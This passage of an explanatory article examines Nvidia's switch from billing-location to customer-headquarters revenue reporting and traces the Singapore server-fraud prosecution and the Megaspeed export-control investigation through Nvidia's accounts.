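Nvidia's switch to sorting revenue by customers' headquarters drew little controversy until November 2026, when Megaspeed was in the news and reporters looked again at Nvidia's Singapore sales. In the Fortune article *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, Rogelberg (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that Nvidia had put Megaspeed on an internal block list in June 2025, and wrote that Singapore disappeared from the figures "around the same time". Nvidia did not respond when Fortune asked whether the block listing and the reporting change were connected.

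In a passage that Slashdot reproduced, the Financial Times also noted that Singapore still accounted for 22% of revenue in July 2025, around the time Nvidia said it began cutting ties with Megaspeed, and that the change of method came next. The blogger kakashiii111 went further and attributed the end of the Singapore line to "creative accounting tricks".

Shiva Rajgopal, a professor of accounting and auditing at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that correlation is not causation, and that public information could not establish whether concerns about Megaspeed had caused the change.

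The dates support his caution. In late August 2025, about two months after the reported block, Nvidia published its largest Singapore figure ever, with a footnote about who the customers were. It didn't drop the Singapore line until November. A suspicious reader could link that change to reporters' questions about Megaspeed, which Nvidia was receiving in October, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* (2026). But the same timeline dates the start of the US investigation to 2024. With so many events, a change at almost any point in 2025 would have fallen close to one of them.

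The effects of the change don't clearly show a motive either. China's share went up, so the change didn't make Nvidia's business there look smaller. But it removed the Singapore line, which had brought Nvidia a year of political trouble, and raised the US share of fiscal 2025 revenue from 47% to 59%.

Some critics wrongly claimed that Nvidia had given no reason for dropping Singapore. The journalist and investor Nicole Perlroth did so on X on 18 November 2026, and two days later the commentator Kevin Bass replied to the same claim by quoting the note from the 2025 filing. News Made Clear checked the filing in *Did Singapore disappear from Nvidia’s revenue table without explanation?* (2026) and confirmed that Nvidia had given a reason. That reason doesn't explain the timing, though, because billing location had the same drawback in all the years Nvidia used it.

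Huang gave a different reason at the Senate hearing in December. He said the change helped shareholders "to understand where our chips were being shipped to", according to IANS. The new table doesn't show where chips were shipped, because it sorts revenue by customers' headquarters. Nvidia prints much the same warning above it as it did above the old one.

### What readers lost and gained

Nvidia has published no figure for its Singapore billings since July 2025, so outsiders cannot tell whether their share of revenue has risen above 22% or fallen sharply. In its fiscal 2026 segment note, Nvidia also did not update the 99% figure or repeat the previous year's disclosure of how little it shipped to Singapore.

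In return they got a much better measure of Chinese companies' purchases, and some information about Taiwan, where many of the chips are built into servers. Nvidia estimated that end customers in the United States and Europe accounted for 76% of its fiscal 2026 data center revenue from Taiwanese companies. It did not say where the end customers for the other 24% were. Taiwanese companies bought $42.3 billion of Nvidia products that year, but that total includes gaming products, so the unexplained part of the data center revenue is less than $10.2 billion.

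Neither way of sorting the revenue shows it by shipping location, which would be more useful for judging diversion. At the December hearing, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott asked for "a complete accounting" of Nvidia's revenue from Singapore, Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries, and of the chips it had sold or shipped there. Huang agreed to provide it.

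## Following documented cases through the accounts

Two cases involving Singapore companies are documented well enough to trace through Nvidia's accounts. One is a fraud prosecution that began in February 2025, and the other is the investigation of Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. In both, the Singapore companies seem to have obtained most of their Nvidia chips inside servers bought from other manufacturers. Nvidia therefore probably recorded much of the revenue under other countries, so even large-scale diversion could have added little to the revenue it billed to Singapore.

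### The server-fraud prosecution

Singapore's police raided several sites on 26 February 2025 after an anonymous tip, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud the next day. Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie were executives of Aperia, a group of Singapore technology companies. Li Ming, a Chinese national, was the controller of the company Luxuriate Your Life.

Prosecutors accused the men of lying to server suppliers about who would end up with the machines. According to techpartner.news' *Singapore charges men with defrauding Dell, Super Micro*, the charge sheets refer to a false promise that the servers would go only to the authorised recipients. In March 2025 a prosecutor told the court that the transactions were worth about $390 million, Reuters reported.

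K. Shanmugam, the home affairs and law minister, described the servers' route on 3 March, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). Dell and Super Micro supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which sent them on to Malaysia. The government did not know whether the servers stayed there, and it suspected that someone had also given Singapore's customs officers a false final destination. Shanmugam said only this about the contents: "We assessed that the servers may contain Nvidia chips." He had asked the United States and Malaysia for more information because Singapore could not see what happened beyond its borders.

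In April 2026, prosecutors charged Jenny Lim, Aperia's chief financial officer, and in July they charged three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life. *Nvidia chips case* (Chua, 2026) reported that by then they had added Asus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to the list of suppliers allegedly deceived. Prosecutors alleged that between November 2023 and February 2025 Wei, Lim and Woon told suppliers that an Aperia company would be the end user. Li allegedly told Super Micro that his company would keep the servers and lease them out. Police barred the sale of a house worth about S$55 million.

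In November 2026 prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports that he was a director of one company and the chief operating officer of another, and that the two companies had allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. Prosecutors treat those servers as the proceeds of Aperia's fraud, so the charges against Shi concern money laundering. Five people and six companies now face charges. If each server held eight AI chips, a common design, the servers contained about 7,300 chips, worth roughly $220 million at $30,000 each.

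These are all still allegations, and they concern Singapore's fraud and money-laundering laws, not US export controls. Fraud convictions would establish that the buyers lied about the end user. Showing diversion to China would also require evidence of which chips the servers contained and where the servers went after Malaysia.

### How Nvidia would have recorded those servers

Companies such as Dell and Super Micro sell their servers to data center operators directly or through intermediaries (Gao and Hawkins, 2025, *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*). In the fraud case, Nvidia's direct customer was probably the server maker, and Aperia was at least one sale further down the chain. Aperia's alleged sales to Shi's companies added another step.

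Nobody has published Nvidia's invoices for these chips, so where it recorded the sales can only be inferred. Nvidia probably billed each manufacturer in its home country, and so recorded the revenue under the United States and Taiwan. Sorting the revenue by customers' headquarters would give the same result.

Nvidia could have counted the sales as Singapore revenue if it billed one of the manufacturers at a Singapore office. The classification would then have depended on how the manufacturer organized its purchasing, not on who bought the finished servers.

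Nvidia's figure for deliveries to Singapore would probably have missed the servers too, because it counts chips where the server maker receives them.

### What Megaspeed bought

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, the Singapore arm of a Chinese video game company. It took its present name in March 2023 and went into cloud computing, renting access to Nvidia chips in data centers. Its reported assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026).

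Estimates of Megaspeed's purchases have risen as reporters have found more records. In October 2025 the New York Times put them at $2 billion. According to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026), Bloomberg later counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware that the company had imported through affiliates by November 2025. Bloomberg also called Megaspeed Southeast Asia's largest buyer of Nvidia chips, according to the same article. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* gives a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion and says the hardware included more than 136,000 GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI. That is at most about $35,000 per GPU.

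In December 2026 Reuters reported a much larger number, $13.3 billion, in contracts that Megaspeed had recorded for export-controlled Nvidia hardware, including deals with a subsidiary of the Chinese technology company Alibaba (The Business Times, *Megaspeed records reveal US$13 billion in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit*, 2026). The number came from internal company documents covering 110 contract approvals in 2024 and 2025.

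The $13.3 billion could be consistent with Bloomberg's count, because Bloomberg counted imports and Reuters counted contracts. Megaspeed may not have completed every order. If it bought servers under one contract and resold them under another, the total might also include them twice.

It is also unclear who paid for the hardware. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show less than $1 million of cash spent on investing activities, although its assets grew by almost $3 billion that year. Suppliers, customers or lenders must have financed most of that growth, or the company acquired the assets in some other way without using its own cash. One of its Malaysian subsidiaries, Speedmatrix, had a financial arrangement with Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that Alibaba owns.

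### Whether the hardware reached China

The largest diversion claim comes from The Information, a technology news site, whose reporting on Megaspeed put the value of chips moved to China at $7.5 billion or more. That is at least $2.7 billion more than the imports other outlets have counted. Both figures could be right if the import records are incomplete, or if The Information used the higher prices buyers in China pay for restricted chips. The documents Reuters reviewed don't settle the question because they neither show hardware reaching China nor identify who used the computing power.

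Until the rules changed in November 2026, Chinese companies could also often use the chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centers abroad. If Alibaba was renting servers that Megaspeed owned in Malaysia, the arrangement might have been lawful. If Megaspeed was acquiring restricted chips on Alibaba's behalf, the October 2023 rules could have required a licence, even if the chips never left Malaysia. The rules would also have applied if Megaspeed had a Chinese parent. Its direct owner since November 2023 has been Swiftdata, a company registered in Singapore.

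Bloomberg found that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. In early 2026, Indonesian police raided the company's local unit at US request and found unused racks but no Nvidia GPUs, according to Hindustan Times' *Indonesian police raided Megaspeed's local unit in early 2026 at US request* (2026). This physical evidence is a good reason to look for the chips, but it doesn't show that they went to China, because Megaspeed could have stored them, installed them at undeclared sites or sold them in a third country.

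### What the authorities have established

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, according to a joint statement by the US Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026). In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of "direct or indirect sales" to the company. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took charge of a criminal investigation. In the statement, the two departments did not announce any charges against Megaspeed but promised action against any criminal conduct "that may have occurred".

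On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four other companies on its Entity List. Suppliers need a licence to send these companies any goods that US export rules cover, and the department will normally refuse it. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diversion. It did not say in the rule that diversion had happened, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) pointed out.

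Singapore's police and customs service had begun their own investigation into possible false declarations in the purchase of servers in February 2025, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). By November 2026 the police had found no offence but had warned Alice Huang and barred her from re-entering the country, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). They were still investigating Megaspeed and six people. Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case* that the ministry complained that the United States had given little help.

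Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A count that matched serial numbers to Nvidia's sales records would be the most direct test of whether chips are missing, provided outsiders could check it. Nvidia has described its dealings with Megaspeed as ordinary business, and said before the 2026 disclosures that it had found no evidence of diversion.

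The two Singapore cases may also overlap. Reuters called the fraud prosecution unrelated to Megaspeed, and the original charges did not name the company. But according to *एनवीडिया विवाद*, a Hindi summary by Jagran, the Wall Street Journal later reported that Li Ming, one of the men charged, had been closely involved in running Megaspeed and in its main business decisions. If so, some servers might appear in both cases, and adding the sums could count them twice.

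### Where Megaspeed's chips would appear

The New York Times reported that Megaspeed bought most of its chips through Inspur's American subsidiary. If so, that subsidiary was probably Nvidia's direct customer for those chips. If Nvidia billed the subsidiary at its American address, it counted the revenue under the United States rather than Singapore. This is again an inference, because the invoices are not public.

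If Nvidia sorted the sales by customers' headquarters, it would have put them under the United States if it used the subsidiary's headquarters or under China if it used the parent's, but not under Singapore. If it used the parent's, the sales would be part of the $7.9 billion or more that Chinese companies bought through addresses outside China in fiscal 2025.

Megaspeed describes itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner and may have bought some chips directly from Nvidia. If Nvidia billed those purchases to Singapore and classed Megaspeed as a Singapore company, Nvidia's published figures imply that they came to less than $192 million of controlled data center compute in the half-year to July 2025, and at most $4.4 billion of all products in fiscal 2025.

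Megaspeed's affiliates imported the hardware, and the subsidiaries on the Entity List are outside Singapore, so most of the servers probably never entered the country. A Singapore company could therefore have become the region's largest buyer of Nvidia chips with little effect on Nvidia's billings or deliveries to Singapore.

Nvidia's June 2025 block had a similar limitation. Megaspeed bought mostly from other companies, so refusing to sell to it directly would have achieved little unless the server makers also refused.

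### How the sums compare with Singapore's billings

The best-known independent estimate of smuggling covers all routes into China. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate was 140,000 chips, worth about $4.2 billion at $30,000 each. Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to Singapore in its fiscal 2025, which covers almost the same period.

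| Sum | Amount | Relative to $23.7 billion | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions in the fraud case | $390 million | 2% | Alleged by prosecutors |
| Chips smuggled to China in 2024, all routes | $4.2 billion | 18% | CNAS middle estimate, priced at $30,000 a chip |
| Megaspeed's imports, 2023 to 2025 | $4.6 to $4.8 billion | 19% to 20% | Reported; not in itself diversion |
| Chips moved to China | At least $7.5 billion | At least 32% | Reported by The Information |
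| Megaspeed's contracts, 2024 and 2025 | $13.3 billion | 56% | Reported from internal documents |

The percentages show only relative size, and they do not mean that 18% or 32% of the goods billed to Singapore went to China. Most of the chips in these cases were probably billed elsewhere. Several of the sums cover more than one year. From February 2023 to July 2025, Nvidia billed Singapore customers about $49.7 billion, and Megaspeed's imports over a slightly longer period were less than a tenth of that. Some of the amounts are prices of complete servers, so Nvidia's revenue from them would have been lower.

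Even if Nvidia had billed all 140,000 smuggled chips in the CNAS middle estimate to Singapore, they would explain only $4.2 billion of the $23.7 billion billed there in fiscal 2025. The remaining $19.5 billion would still have been 15% of Nvidia's revenue, more than Singapore's 11% share the year before. If Nvidia had instead billed all the smuggled chips to American and Taiwanese server makers, the $23.7 billion would include none of them.

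The CNAS estimate is very uncertain because smugglers hide their sales. The chips would be worth $300 million if there were 10,000 of them and $9 billion if there were 300,000. Cases brought by American prosecutors support a total in the billions. The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that, under the Trump administration, the government had charged 17 defendants in six investigations with smuggling "billions of dollars' worth" of semiconductors.

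### The November 2026 curbs

The Commerce Department published its new licence rule for chips bound for several Southeast Asian countries because the US government wanted to close routes that it believed Chinese companies were using to obtain the chips. Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries* reports that cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences.

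The Financial Times reported on 26 November that Nvidia had halted server shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. Dell and Super Micro then told buyers there that Nvidia would not allow their orders to ship, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026). The newspaper's sources did not know whether the halt would last only until the companies worked out how to comply.

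Both the rule and the halt depend on where the servers are going. So a Singapore company that orders servers from Dell for a data center in Malaysia now faces the restrictions, even if Nvidia records the chip sale under the United States.
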